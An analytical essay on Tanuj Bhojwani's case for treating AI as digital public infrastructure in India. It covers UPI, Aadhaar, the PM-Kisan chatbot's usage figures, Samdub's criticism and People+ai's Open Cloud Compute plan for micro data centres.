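# Tanuj Bhojwani's case for AI as digital public infrastructure in India

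## India's digital public infrastructure and Bhojwani's work before 2023

Tanuj Bhojwani, an Indian technologist and writer, has argued that India should approach artificial intelligence (AI) as it approached digital identity and payments, through shared systems, published rules that any organisation can follow, and components that anyone can reuse. He argued this mainly as head of People+ai, an initiative of the non-profit EkStep Foundation, and sometimes with Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and was founding chairman of the agency behind India's digital identity system.

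Digital public infrastructure (DPI) is the usual name for shared digital systems, such as those for identity or payments, that many public and private services can build on. India's set, which covers identity, payments and consent-based data sharing, is called India Stack.

### A payment between two banks and two apps

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) connects different banks and payment apps. A customer using PhonePe can therefore pay a shopkeeper who uses Google Pay and a different bank in a few seconds.

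The customer scans the shop's QR code, which contains the shopkeeper's payment address, a short label that stands in for the account number. She enters the amount and her PIN. PhonePe sends the request through a partner bank to a central switch run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a company that Indian banks own and the central bank regulates. The switch looks up the shopkeeper's account and sends the customer's bank a request to take out the money. Once that bank has checked the PIN and the balance, the switch sends the shopkeeper's bank an instruction to credit the same amount, and both apps show a confirmation. The banks later settle what they owe each other in batches.

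UPI standardises the parts that every payment needs: the address format, the messages between apps, banks and the switch, and the way a customer authorises a debit. Everything else is open to competition. PhonePe and Google Pay can both reach any account on the network, so neither can win customers by offering to reach more shops. They compete instead on ease of use, rewards, services for merchants and the financial products they sell alongside payments.

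UPI was handling more than 10 billion transactions a month when Nilekani and Bhojwani described the system in F&D (2023), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. In November 2026 it handled 24.72 billion, according to *Festive cheer* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS on NPCI's data. That was 21% more than a year earlier, though slightly below October's 25.47 billion. In the first half of 2026, UPI carried 86.7% of all Indian payment transactions but only 9.6% of their value. People use it mostly for small sums, and the November figures work out at an average of about 1,260 rupees a payment.

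Cost is one feature of UPI that complicates its use as a model for other fields. Nilekani and Bhojwani wrote that users pay one another "instantly and at no cost", but banks and the government have had to cover much of the cost of running the network. NPCI planned to start charging merchants a fee on some UPI payments from 15 October 2026, but then postponed it until after the Diwali festival. IANS reported that NPCI said it would announce a new date separately.

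The other is concentration. Entrackr's *PhonePe gains market share in November, Google Pay sees marginal dip* put PhonePe's share of UPI transactions in November 2025 at 45.6% and Google Pay's at 34.4%. Walmart backs PhonePe and Alphabet owns Google Pay, so two apps backed by large American companies handled four-fifths of the transactions on India's public payment network. Users are protected because they can switch apps and still pay the same people, but this has not produced a market of many similar-sized firms.

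### Identity, data sharing and open networks

Aadhaar, the identity system, only checks whether a person is the one to whom a given 12-digit number belongs. Someone opening a bank account gives the number along with a fingerprint, an iris or face scan, or a one-time code sent to a phone. The Aadhaar authority compares these with its records and returns a yes or a no. A yes does not establish that the person is a citizen or qualifies for a particular benefit; the bank or welfare office must check that separately. Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma (2025), in *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*, a volume from the think tank Observer Research Foundation, put Aadhaar's coverage at 1.3 billion people, or 96.8% of the population.

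The Account Aggregator framework lets people share their financial records. For example, a small trader might want a loan but have only a bank statement to show their income. The lender requests the records through an account aggregator, a company licensed by the central bank. The aggregator tells the trader which lender is asking, which records it wants, why, and for how long. If the trader agrees, the bank sends the encrypted records to the lender through the aggregator, which cannot read them.

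Nilekani and Bhojwani wrote in F&D that, thanks to this framework, the data from India's public systems "remain under the citizens' control". That overstates what the framework can do, because it governs only the release of financial records, and DPI generates many other kinds of data. Once a lender has a copy of the records, the trader's control depends on the law and the lender's conduct. India passed a general data protection act in August 2023, a few months before the essay appeared, but Srinivasan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that enforcement had yet to begin.

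Beckn is more decentralised than UPI. Every UPI payment passes through NPCI's switch, while Beckn is an open protocol, a set of published rules that let systems run by different organisations exchange requests without having to route each transaction through a single company.

On a conventional ride-hailing platform, for example, one company runs the passenger's app and the driver's app, matches the two, sets the price and takes a commission. Under Beckn, the passenger's app and the driver's service can belong to different companies, like the two payment apps in the vegetable shop. The passenger's app sends out a search in a standard format, giving the pick-up point and destination, and any driver-side service on the network can reply with an offer. The passenger picks one, and further standard messages confirm the booking, track the vehicle and report the end of the trip. A shared registry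 lets each service verify the others' identity.

Namma Yatri, which uses Beckn, began in Bangalore in November 2022 in collaboration with the auto-rickshaw drivers' union. Drivers pay a flat fee instead of a percentage commission. A year later, according to F&D, the app was arranging close to 90,000 rides a day, almost as many as the city's ride-hailing companies. This is good evidence that drivers and passengers will take up a cheaper service. It is weaker evidence for the protocol, because the figure covers only one app, and a cheap app could have attracted the same drivers without an open network. A better test of Beckn would be the number of rides in which the passenger and driver came through different companies.

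### Infrastructure and public goods

Srinivasan and colleagues use the definition of DPI from India's G20 task force on the subject. It covers shared digital systems that are secure and interoperable, use open standards, and give fair access to services across a whole society. It also includes the rules that govern these systems, so software alone does not qualify.

Srinivasan and colleagues place India's approach between two others. In some countries, private platforms own the whole system and keep rivals out, while in others the government builds everything, including the service citizens use. In India, they write, the state and its regulators supply the legal and technical framework, and private firms build on it for profit. They compare this to a railway in which the government lays the track, shared software acts as the signals, and public and private services are the trains. UPI fits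 this comparison loosely, since banks own the company that runs its switch.

A digital public good is openly licensed software, data, models, standards or other content that anyone may reuse. It differs from digital public infrastructure, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. The United Nations definition, which Srinivasan and colleagues quote, also requires digital public goods to respect privacy and do no harm, and it explicitly includes open AI models.

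Sunbird, which EkStep's *Footprints* presents as open-source infrastructure, is a digital public good. A developer anywhere can copy the code and build a learning platform with it, as the Indian government did for its school platform DIKSHA. UPI, which is a DPI, can't be copied in the same way. Another country can imitate its design, but UPI's value comes from the banks and apps already connected to it and the rules that bind them. A digital public good may become part of a DPI or sit unused in a code repository.

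Even specialists use the terms digital public good (DPG) and digital public infrastructure (DPI) loosely. Srinivasan and colleagues warn against confusing them, but a few pages later they treat a postal project as an example of "location as a DPG" while quoting its description as a "digital address DPI".

An openly licensed AI language model is a digital public good that a start-up can download for free, but the licence is of little use if the start-up cannot afford the computers to run it. Giving many start-ups dependable access to those computers would require infrastructure, in the form of a working system of suppliers, prices and rules.

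### AI on DPI and AI as DPI

Proposals to join AI to India's public systems come in two kinds.

"AI on DPI" means AI services that use the existing systems. A farmer might ask a voice assistant about a subsidy, prove her identity through Aadhaar and receive the money through UPI. The AI is another application, like PhonePe, and the identity and payment systems stay the same. Ghani (2025), in *AI on India Stack*, proposes such services for agriculture and health care and lists obstacles including a shortage of AI skills, gaps in infrastructure and the number of people without digital access.

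"AI as DPI" means treating the inputs to AI as infrastructure, with the aim of making them available through shared, interoperable systems. These inputs are compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run models), datasets and the models themselves. *Open House on DEPA Training #2*, from iSPIRT, a Bengaluru technology think tank where Bhojwani once worked, describes a "DPI for AI", a set of technical and legal rules under which organisations could pool data for training models without giving up privacy. The scheme would use many people's records to build a model, whereas an account aggregator moves one person's records to one lender.

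AI on DPI can succeed with models bought from abroad, provided that they work in Indian languages and the public systems admit the new services. AI as DPI has to address the supply of computing power, which makes it harder to compare with payments. An extra UPI message costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from other users, whereas an hour on an AI chip is expensive and keeps other companies from using that chip. A protocol can help customers find idle chips that someone has already bought, but it doesn't supply new ones.

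Bhojwani has supported both Aadhaar and UPI. In The Hard Copy's interview *Tanuj Bhojwani, Head, people+ai, on India’s AI Future*, he counts their rapid adoption among the reasons to expect wide use of AI in India. He also names three weaknesses on the supply side: gaps in data, a lack of foundational models for the Indian context, and "extremely high computing costs". People+ai later responded to the computing costs with Open Cloud Compute, a plan for a network of computing providers.

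### From drones to People+ai

Bhojwani came to AI through technology policy. He earned a degree in chemical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and then studied liberal arts on the Young India Fellowship, according to SHRM's *Tanuj Bhojwani*, a conference biography. He co-founded a drone company and worked as an investor before becoming a fellow at iSPIRT, where he worked on policy for digital identity, payments, data protection and drones. The iSPIRT fellowship ran from July 2018 to July 2022, according to me.sh's *Tanuj Bhojwani*, an automatically generated profile and therefore a weak source for dates.

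iSPIRT calls itself a "think-and-do tank" and sums up its approach as public technology for private innovation. The means are open APIs, the published interfaces through which one program can use another. Bhojwani's work on drones is an example of the method outside finance. Indian operators had previously needed to give 90 days' notice and collect clearances from several government bodies. The Digital Sky system replaced this with one place to register a drone and apply for permission. Its central rule was "No Permission, No Takeoff": a drone should be unable to fly unless the government has approved the flight. iSPIRT's *What lies beyond the horizon* shows Bhojwani explaining the rule at an event on the system. As with UPI, the state fixed a common procedure and left companies to build the products that would comply with it. Digital Sky is also a reminder that shared infrastructure can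 be an instrument of control as well as of access.

His link with digital public goods was more direct. ICEGOV's *Tanuj Bhojwani*, another conference biography, calls him a founding board member of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body that promotes openly licensed technology for development. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and iSPIRT launched the alliance in 2019, according to Policy Commons' *Digital Public Goods Alliance*. An interim group of these co-founders ran it until a governing board took over in January 2022, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGA Welcomes Governance Board* (2022). The me.sh profile dates Bhojwani's membership from that month, so he appears to have been a founding member of the board rather than a founder of the alliance. Board seats belong to organisations, and by November 2023 the alliance listed EkStep among its board members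 and no longer listed iSPIRT, which would fit Bhojwani's own move from iSPIRT to EkStep.

Before they wrote about AI, Bhojwani and Nilekani co-wrote *The Art of Bitfulness*, a book of advice on keeping a healthy relationship with phones and other personal technology.

According to me.sh, Bhojwani worked as a consultant to the United Nations Development Programme after leaving iSPIRT and became head of People+ai in June 2023. Its parent organisation, EkStep, dates from 2015 and supports the building of digital public goods. Early Childhood Matters' *Shankar Maruwada* records that Nandan and Rohini Nilekani founded EkStep with Maruwada, an early member of the Aadhaar team who also named Aadhaar. The Hard Copy notes that EkStep's leadership overlaps considerably with the group that built Aadhaar. Bhojwani therefore had access to people who had built the systems he held up as a model and knew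 how they worked, but these colleagues also had a stake in the conclusion that the model should spread.

Bhojwani described People+ai as "a tiny team" working with many volunteers. They looked for uses of AI that could matter to very large numbers of Indians, helped build the infrastructure for those uses, assembled groups to work on particular problems, and publicised Indian work on AI. People+ai invites individual volunteers and organisations to take part, so it works more as a convenor than an AI developer.

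Bhojwani was head of People+ai when his essay with Nilekani appeared in December 2023, and still held the post during the Hard Copy interview. It is unclear whether he has since left and, if so, when. EkStep's *A people-centric transformation* still lists the initiative, now spelled "PeoplePlus AI", among the foundation's projects.

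## The 2023 argument: build AI on public systems and start from people's problems

Nilekani and Bhojwani opened their December 2023 F&D essay by predicting that, before the end of the decade, more people would use AI every day in India than in any other country. They gave three reasons: "India needs it, India is ready for it, and India will do it."

### Need, readiness and action

Nilekani and Bhojwani mostly describe a need for access. They begin with the economy: companies that want to depend less on China are looking for other places to make goods and buy software, and India has the workers, with an average age of 28 compared with 44 in Europe. This is a reason to expect growth, but it does little to show that India needs AI. Language and literacy make the better argument. Two Indians picked at random have a 36% chance of sharing a language, and about one person in four cannot read or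 write. People who can't read need an agent to fill in welfare forms and deal with the office, and the agent may be misinformed or corrupt. Nilekani and Bhojwani write that India's difficulty has always been "in the distribution, not the solution". Software that understands speech could let people deal with the state themselves.

This only works if the software handles the languages of the people who most need help. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, gives the example of a user who asks an AI model how to cook hari ba subzi, a dish commonly known among the Ho people of eastern India. The model treats the name as a misspelling and explains how to make a vegetable stir-fry.

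As evidence that India is ready for AI, Nilekani and Bhojwani cite its 790 million mobile broadband users, Aadhaar and UPI. They also call India a "tabula rasa", free of the old systems that Western countries have to overhaul. These two claims are in tension, because Nilekani and Bhojwani want AI to build on Aadhaar, UPI and the government's welfare databases, which are existing systems.

Their evidence that India "will do it" includes its software industry, which exports nearly $250 billion a year, and its developers, who outnumber those of every country but the United States on the code-sharing service GitHub. Their main example is a chatbot for PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays landowning farming families 6,000 rupees a year in three instalments. Farmers can ask the chatbot aloud whether they qualify, how their application is going and whether a payment has gone out. The government launched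 it with EkStep in September 2023, and more than 500,000 people used it on the first day. That is good evidence that the government can attract users to a new service, but little evidence of whether the answers helped. Nilekani and Bhojwani praise EkStep's work without disclosing that Nilekani co-founded it.

Nearly everything in the essay is about AI built on existing digital public infrastructure. The chatbot is built on PM-Kisan, a payment scheme that already uses Aadhaar, and it changes neither. Apolitical, a network for public servants, notes in a case study that the chatbot can give a farmer a personal answer because PM-Kisan already held a record for each recipient. The essay's advice is "not to look too hard at the technology" and to look for problems that older technology has failed to solve. The essay says little about who would supply the chips and models.

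### What Bhojwani adds in the interview

Bhojwani gives his fullest account of these ideas on his own in the undated interview with The Hard Copy. He repeats the three grounds almost exactly and predicts that India will be "the AI use case capital of the world by 2030". A use case here means a specific problem of specific people that AI is meant to solve.

Here use cases are only one layer of what India needs, alongside infrastructure, talent and policy. Bhojwani says start-ups face shared obstacles, including gaps in data, models and affordable computing, which slow them down or leave access to AI in a few hands. He wants developers to work together as open-source programmers do, sharing knowledge, tools and code as digital public goods so that they don't each have to solve the same problems. This proposal is closer to the idea of AI as DPI than anything in the essay.

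His advice to founders is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He says AI will have to be "a transaction economy", because even Google and ChatGPT charge $20 a month for access and advertising won't cover the cost. He therefore advises founders to look for uses that matter to very large numbers of Indians. But the people in the essay who cannot fill in a welfare form are also the least able to pay for each transaction, so someone else, probably the state or a charity, would have to pay for them.

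### Bhojwani's view of risk

Bhojwani names three worries about AI: lost jobs, new monopolies and wider inequality. He says that if nobody acts, India will get "a future by default", in which technology shapes people. He wants "a future by design", which society, government and the market would work out together.

One of People+ai's contributions was the AI Promise, a pledge about their own conduct that developers and organisations make to build trust with users. Bhojwani calls it "self-declared", so it appears to depend on each signatory's good faith.

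He recommends adapting to AI's effect on jobs. Cameras ended portrait painting as a profession, he says, but there are probably more photographers now than there ever were portrait painters. Even if that is true, it would be little comfort to the painters who lost their work. A reader made a similar point, commenting that India faces mass job losses without the safety nets of Western countries.

He also objects to how Western companies talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. He thinks their pitch of "something bigger than ourselves that will run the world" frightens people and that most cannot follow it. People+ai's alternative is Adarsh Intelligence, a mascot in the form of a helpful, playful child, named after the Adarsh Balak ("ideal boy") posters that once hung in Indian classrooms. An illustration shows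 Adarsh writing in a register in front of a woman in a sari. Another reader asked why the mascot had to be male and why he was filling in a form for a woman.

Bhojwani is objecting here to a style of talking about AI. He does not argue that AGI is impossible or far off, and he does not discuss what India should do if American or Chinese companies build it. Neither he nor Nilekani considers in these texts how people might lose control of very capable systems, or how criminals and hostile states might use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. The more surprising omission is the mistakes AI makes. A farmer who is wrongly told by a government chatbot that she doesn't qualify may give up, and the only safeguard they mention is releasing features gradually.

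### What became of the PM-Kisan chatbot

The chatbot, called Kisan e-Mitra, was still running in June 2026. It launched in five languages, and News On AIR (2023), the news service of India's public broadcaster, reported then that it would cover all 22 of the country's official languages "in a short period". Almost three years later it covered 11, according to the Press Information Bureau's *23rd Instalment of PM-KISAN* (2026).

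Its usage is hard to establish because the official figures conflict. An Apolitical case study, produced partly by an AI tool, cites government figures from April 2025 of over 20,000 queries a day and 9.2 million in total. By December 2025, the Press Information Bureau was reporting over 8,000 a day and 9.3 million in total. Even at the lower rate, farmers would have asked about 1.7 million questions between those dates, but the reported total grew by only about 100,000.

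The number of farmers is also unclear. TelecomTalk quotes a ministerial reply from March 2026 that puts it at more than 5.3 million. Wadhwani AI, a non-profit that upgraded the chatbot in February 2024, claims a much lower figure in *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*. It reports about 290,000 farmers between the upgrade and July 2025, and 3 million resolved "grievances". Most of those must have been ordinary questions, since the scheme's portal recorded only 24,605 grievances in the 2024–25 financial year.

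If the figure of 8,000 questions a day is right, the chatbot is a small part of the scheme. About 94.4 million farmers received the June 2026 instalment, so it answers roughly one question a year for every 32 of them. At that rate, it would take two months to receive as many questions as it had users on launch day. Low use doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot has failed, because farmers who are paid on time have no reason to use it.

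Some of the demand may also be moving to Bharat-VISTAAR, a broader assistant that the government introduced in 2026 to cover PM-Kisan along with crops, weather and other schemes. Firstpost reported that farmers can reach it by dialling a number. For someone who cannot read, that works better than a chatbot inside a website or app. By July it had handled over 7.2 million queries from just over 300,000 farmers, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

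These numbers don't measure whether farmers are better off. In February 2026 members of parliament asked whether the government had assessed how its digital farming programmes affected productivity and income. For the chatbot, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026) gives only the chatbot's languages and query counts. In July a minister told parliament that the government had not comprehensively assessed AI in farming. A month later the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) said digital tools had helped improve farm productivity, but the World Bank supports those tools and so is not a neutral source.

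The most encouraging result comes from a simpler service that needed neither a chatbot nor a conversation in the farmer's own dialect. In a 2025 pilot, the government texted 38.8 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. The Press Information Bureau reported that between 31% and 52% of the farmers surveyed changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land, though this does not show that their harvests improved.

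### Two forecasts

In the interview Bhojwani said that AI could contribute up to $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025. He gave no source, and "could" and "up to" make the claim hard to refute. The figure was almost certainly far too high. It is twice the annual software and IT exports that he and Nilekani cited in 2023, and that industry had been growing for decades. At the end of 2025 EkStep's chief executive, Shankar Maruwada, and the consultant Angela Chitkara wrote in *Fortune* that organisations had managed to do little with AI and that "AI adoption remains on the sidelines" (Maruwada and Chitkara (2025), in *AI adoption at scale is hard. Just look at India*).

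The forecast for 2030 can't be judged yet, and its two versions need different tests. Maruwada and Chitkara credit Nilekani with predicting that India will be the "use-case capital", a prediction Bhojwani also makes himself. Nobody has defined that term, and counting projects would be a poor way to judge whether India has earned it. Participants in a discussion at India's 2026 AI summit, reported by the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that countries still have no common standard for what "impact" means.

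A survey could settle the essay's version of the bet, which is about the number of daily users. India's population gives Nilekani and Bhojwani a good chance of winning, but they could win even if the rest of their argument didn't hold. They would win if several hundred million Indians talked to ChatGPT or Gemini every day, even if none of those conversations involved Aadhaar, UPI or a public service.

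### Samdub's criticism

That possibility is close to the centre of the most thorough attack on the idea, Mila Samdub's *India as the 'AI Use Case Capital of the World'* (2025). Samdub, who studies digital infrastructure and is a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, calls talk of use cases hype that serves the government, the software industry and global technology companies better than it serves the poor. Samdub quotes the line about not looking too hard at the technology and attributes it to Nilekani alone, although Bhojwani co-wrote it.

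Samdub's first complaint is about who owns the technology behind generative AI. Nvidia sells the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan with equipment from the Dutch firm ASML, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the data centres and models. India could lead the world in applications and still depend on these companies to run them. This is a fair criticism of the essay but less fair to Bhojwani, who lists missing models and expensive computing among India's problems in the interview. Still, the two want different things, since cheap and plentiful access to Nvidia's chips would go a long way towards meeting Bhojwani's complaint but would not address Samdub's.

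Samdub also doubts that start-ups will serve the poor at all. In a 2024 survey of more than 120 Indian generative AI start-ups, which had raised over $1.2 billion in five years, 70% sold only to other organisations. Agriculture was not among their five main fields. Samdub also cites a venture capital report that called the poorest billion Indians "unmonetizable". This evidence weakens the hope expressed in the essay that a lively start-up scene will take on India's social problems. It is weaker evidence against public projects such as the PM-Kisan chatbot, which came from a ministry and non-profits. But public projects can fade too. Samdub gives the example of Jugalbandi, a chatbot about government services that Microsoft and IIT Madras released to great publicity in 2023. By May 2025 its website was inactive, and Samdub could find no figures on its use.

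The deepest disagreement is over what keeps people poor. Nilekani and Bhojwani think India often has the solution and fails to distribute it. Samdub thinks the solution is missing in farming, health and education, and that India needs structural reform and mass employment, which AI use cases will not supply. Each side is right about some problems. The essay's view fits PM-Kisan, where the money exists and a farmer may only need to find out why it hasn't arrived, but it doesn't fit a village that has no doctor.

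Other writers agree with starting from people's problems. Vipra (2024), in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, asks for "appropriate solutions for real problems", but wants the government to put public welfare ahead of the short-term wishes of large Indian companies. Samdub goes further and wants poor people to own and produce AI as well as use it, but concedes that real alternatives are "largely speculative".

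### Did Aadhaar help or harm the poor?

Samdub writes that relying on systems such as Aadhaar "may have harmed the poor more than it helped them", which would weaken the case for building AI on those systems. But Samdub does not describe the harm or estimate its size. Maruwada and Chitkara argue the opposite just as briefly, with an estimate that Aadhaar has saved half a trillion dollars by reducing waste and duplication. Total savings can't show whether Aadhaar helped the poor on balance, because spending falls whether the person who loses a payment is a fraudster or a genuine claimant. Field experiments comparing welfare delivery with and without Aadhaar checks could distinguish the two, but neither article describes one.

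The distinction matters in PM-Kisan, where farmers must link their bank accounts to Aadhaar and complete an electronic identity check before they can be paid. By December 2025 the authorities had recovered about 4.2 billion rupees from ineligible recipients. One national campaign also added more than 10 million eligible farmers who hadn't been receiving the money, and a drive in September 2024 added over 3 million more by clearing a backlog of registrations. The Press Information Bureau does not say why these farmers had been left out. The reasons could include missing land records or slow state offices as well as Aadhaar. A 2022 study in Uttar Pradesh, which the agriculture ministry sponsored, found household farm income 9.85% higher among recipients than among other farmers, but that comparison concerns the cash, not the identity check.

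### A stricter definition of a use case

Bhojwani's colleagues came closest to replying to Samdub, though they don't mention the criticism. *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, by Shalini Kapoor, a chief strategist at EkStep, and Tanvi Lall, director of strategy at People+ai, starts with a familiar failure (Kapoor and Lall, 2026). A government department tries out an AI assistant and everyone is impressed, but a month later the staff are still following the old procedure because nobody trusts the new one or knows who is responsible for its mistakes. In a podcast the same month, Singh, Kapoor and Lall (2026) drew on research into more than 1,000 use cases to discuss why so many projects stall after the demonstration.

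Kapoor and Lall's remedy is to define a use case more strictly, as a promise that a particular kind of user, in a known setting, will get a better result. They argue that launching a chatbot is not enough. Whoever proposes a use case has to say who will use the system, what would make them trust it, what problem it solves, and how it will get from a trial to millions of people. Projects that answer these questions repeatedly need the same things, such as usable data, speech recognition in many accents, staff training and rules for when a human should take over. Kapoor and Lall want organisations to build these once and reuse them, and to count systems in reliable use instead of pilots. This applies Bhojwani's argument for shared components to the everyday work of government offices.

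Kisan e-Mitra meets about half of this definition. It has a clear user, the farmer waiting for a payment, and a clear problem, but no published result. The government could measure how many trips to an office the chatbot saves, since one trip can cost a day's earnings, or how much sooner a missing payment arrives. The number of queries measures neither, and it rises when a farmer repeats a question because the answers are useless.

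The definition would address much of Samdub's complaint about hype, since a project with no measurable benefit would not meet it. But Kapoor and Lall don't discuss who should own the chips, data centres and models that Indian services use, and they mention the lack of affordable computing only as a barrier for innovators in Africa. A ministry could meet every part of their definition with a model rented from Google, and would then have to pay whatever Google charged.

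## Open Cloud Compute, 2023 to 2024: a shared market for computing power

Open Cloud Compute (OCC) was People+ai's plan for an open network on which customers could find and rent computers from many independent providers, including small local data centres. It was meant to free Indian companies from having to rent at whatever price Google, Amazon or Microsoft set. These very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, sell computing power together with storage, security and ready-made software.

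Open Cloud Compute is the most concrete project Bhojwani worked on that treats AI as digital public infrastructure, though colleagues ran it day to day. The project's GitHub page lists Tanvi Lall and Swaroop Rajagopalan as its "anchors".

People+ai circulated a concept paper in late 2023 and asked compute providers and customers for comments. People+ai wanted readers to bring "imaginative exploration over a critical evaluation stance", which suggests the plan was at an early stage. In December the team presented the plan at a workshop at the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi. Mohanty and Ranjan (2024), in *India's Compute Conundrum*, an essay on the summit, described a proposed "DPI for compute" that would let small businesses move their work away from hyperscalers and avoid dependence on a single supplier.

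In early 2024, Rajagopalan, Bhojwani and Lall (2024), in *Mid-Q1CY24 update for [OCC]*, set a modest goal for the year: to take the network live and complete more than one transaction between an Indian provider and a customer.

People+ai launched OCC on 7 May 2024 with 24 partner organisations. According to BloombergQuint's *Nilekani-Backed Open Cloud Compute Could Challenge Big Tech's Data Centre Raj*, four were American (Oracle, AMD, Dell and IBM) and most of the others were Indian, ranging from the giant Tata Communications to Vigyanlabs, which runs a small solar-powered data centre in Mysore. The article said computing would be available "for a fraction of the cost" of the large providers but quoted no prices. Medial's *People+ai partners with 24 tech organisations to enable open cloud compute infra* reported that some partners expected to sell computing power and others to buy it.

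### How an order would work

The progress report describes a search service for computing power, common interfaces like Beckn's, and certificates and registries that would help customers decide whom to trust. The network would also recognise micro data centres as a category of provider and give them financial, technical and policy support.

Suppose a start-up wants to run an openly licensed language model that answers shoppers' questions in Kannada. The model is already trained, so the start-up needs computing power only to run it, which is called inference. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes in a common format, so one mid-range GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work, would be enough. *Beckn Protocol*, a case study of the standard, divides a transaction into discovery, ordering, fulfilment and post-fulfilment, and an OCC order could follow the same stages.

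The start-up's app would send out a request for one GPU in India for three months, and providers would reply with offers. To compare the offers, the start-up would need every provider to describe its machines in the same way, including their memory, network speed and software. The progress report left this standard for a later phase. It suggested starting with a simple Craigslist-like list of who had spare machines and what they charged.

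The cheapest offer might come from a company the start-up had never heard of, so the start-up would check the company's certificate in a registry. The progress report lists trust among the open questions and doesn't explain who would issue certificates, what a provider would have to prove, or who could withdraw a certificate after repeated failures.

Once the two sides had agreed a price, the start-up would pay, load its model onto the machine and begin answering shoppers. With common interfaces, the same commands would work on any provider's machines. The report leaves out how payment would work and who would be liable for lost data, and it raises the question of whether customers would trust the network with their code and data. The project's GitHub page lists the technical architecture as a task that still needed volunteers.

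If the machine then failed during a busy sale, the start-up would need a refund and a replacement within minutes. Neither the report nor the GitHub page has a procedure for disputes or for moving work between providers. Beckn's ride-hailing networks can work with simpler procedures, because a passenger whose driver cancels just books another car, while a company may have to recover its data as well as replace the failed server.

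### What customers told the team

People+ai tested demand through two surveys completed by leaders at 35 organisations and seven interviews, six with founders of software companies and one with an electronics manufacturer. The sample is too small to describe the Indian market, but the team candidly reported results that complicated the case for the plan.

Young start-ups had little reason to look for cheaper computing because global cloud companies gave them credits worth $300,000 to $400,000, which could last almost three years. Start-ups also wanted managed services, in which the provider sets up and maintains the machines. Google Cloud could build a complete training cluster from a customer's specifications, but customers of Indian providers had to run every part of the process themselves. That took three or four engineers, whose salaries could easily cancel out the savings on hardware.

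Growing companies were better prospects. As they expanded, they began to worry about cost, and egress charges (the fees for moving data out of a cloud) were a heavy expense for them. The team had heard that Indian providers didn't charge these fees and that a few customers had switched for that reason. A few founders said they would consider an Indian provider but didn't know which ones were credible or could perform as well as the global companies.

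A directory with reliable checks on each provider would have helped these founders even without a common protocol, but it would have done little for the start-ups relying on credits. Rajagopalan and colleagues saw the dilemma and had not decided which group to serve first. Their advisers included the heads of Vigyanlabs and of NeevCloud, an AI infrastructure start-up, as well as a team from Oracle's cloud business. All three companies could have sold computing through OCC, so their enthusiasm did not show that customers wanted it.

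Nobody had good figures for demand across India either. Mohanty (2024) found no reliable data on how much of the country's existing capacity was in use, according to *Compute for India*, a summary of meetings with officials, founders and researchers. Chips can sit idle even when they are scarce. In February 2026, only 15,114 of the roughly 40,000 GPUs on the government's subsidised portal were in use. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) suggests that bureaucratic delays might be the reason.

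### Ten thousand small data centres

India would need about 10,000 micro data centres under the OCC model, according to a partner's announcement in The Fast Mode. Global Biz Outlook's *The Top Companies Support The Move To Create An Open Cloud Compute* repeats the figure without giving a basis for it.

Very few such centres existed. *Micro is the new mega*, a People+ai study by Mandi, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024), defines a micro data centre as one that draws between 25 and 300 kilowatts. Bhojwani is not among its authors. The study puts the number in India at "fewer than 10" in one place and exactly 10 in another, and even that may be too high. Of the seven operators it names, two work out of other companies' data centres, one supplies containers but runs no centre of its own, and one has a capacity of a megawatt, more than three times the study's upper limit.

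Ten thousand centres would draw between 250 and 3,000 megawatts. Forecasters had put the total capacity of India's data centres at 1,048 megawatts at the end of 2023, so at the upper end OCC's network would have needed almost three times that capacity. The study identifies about 119 cities as possible locations, an average of about 84 centres per city.

The study also predicts that an investment of 60 crore rupees (600 million) in a micro data centre could yield "up to 3 times" the return of a larger one. At that price, 10,000 centres would cost 6 trillion rupees, about 58 times the budget of the government's AI programme.

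The prediction rests on a table of costs over five years:

| Cost over five years, in crores of rupees | "Green" data centre | Traditional data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and software | 13.65 | 58.87 |
| Staff | 14.54 | 27.10 |
| Electricity | 0.33 | 14.32 |
| Bandwidth | 19.20 | 19.20 |
| Everything else | 12.31 | 21.97 |
| Total | 60.03 | 141.46 |

The table contains no revenue figures, which are needed to calculate a return. If each centre earned 200 crore rupees, the green one would make a profit of about 140 crore and the traditional one about 59 crore. If each earned 100 crore, the green one would make 40 crore and the traditional one would lose 41 crore. The green centre's advantage could be three times or almost any other figure, depending on revenue. The table also leaves out the cost of land. This omission probably favours the traditional centre, since land is cheaper in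 the smaller cities where Mandi and colleagues want to build.

A more basic problem is that the table compares two ways of designing a data centre, not small centres with large ones. More than half of the saving comes from computers and software, mainly because the green design uses open-source programs and simpler storage equipment. Larger centres could also adopt this design, as the study itself notes. It also warns that the reliability of open-source software for running GPUs needs further investigation. The green design resembles the Mysore centre of Vigyanlabs, whose chief executive, Srinivas Varadarajan, is one of the study's authors.

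People+ai had argued on GitHub that starting a cloud business took far less money and expertise than before. The study, however, reports that lenders see micro data centres as risky and charge high interest. A builder needs approvals from nearly 30 government bodies, and international certificates can cost $200,000. A centre with 20 racks takes 18 to 24 months to build, so one started on the day OCC launched would have opened between November 2025 and May 2026, long after the deadline for the network's first transactions.

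### Do small centres suit inference better than training?

Small centres suit inference better than training because a provider can split inference among them. Each shopper's question is independent of the others, so a hundred centres can each answer some of them. The chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections between them. According to the study, most of India's second-tier cities have fibre links of 1 or 10 gigabits a second, far slower than the connections inside a large AI cluster. A network of small centres would therefore struggle to train a large model, even if customers could book all of it through one app.

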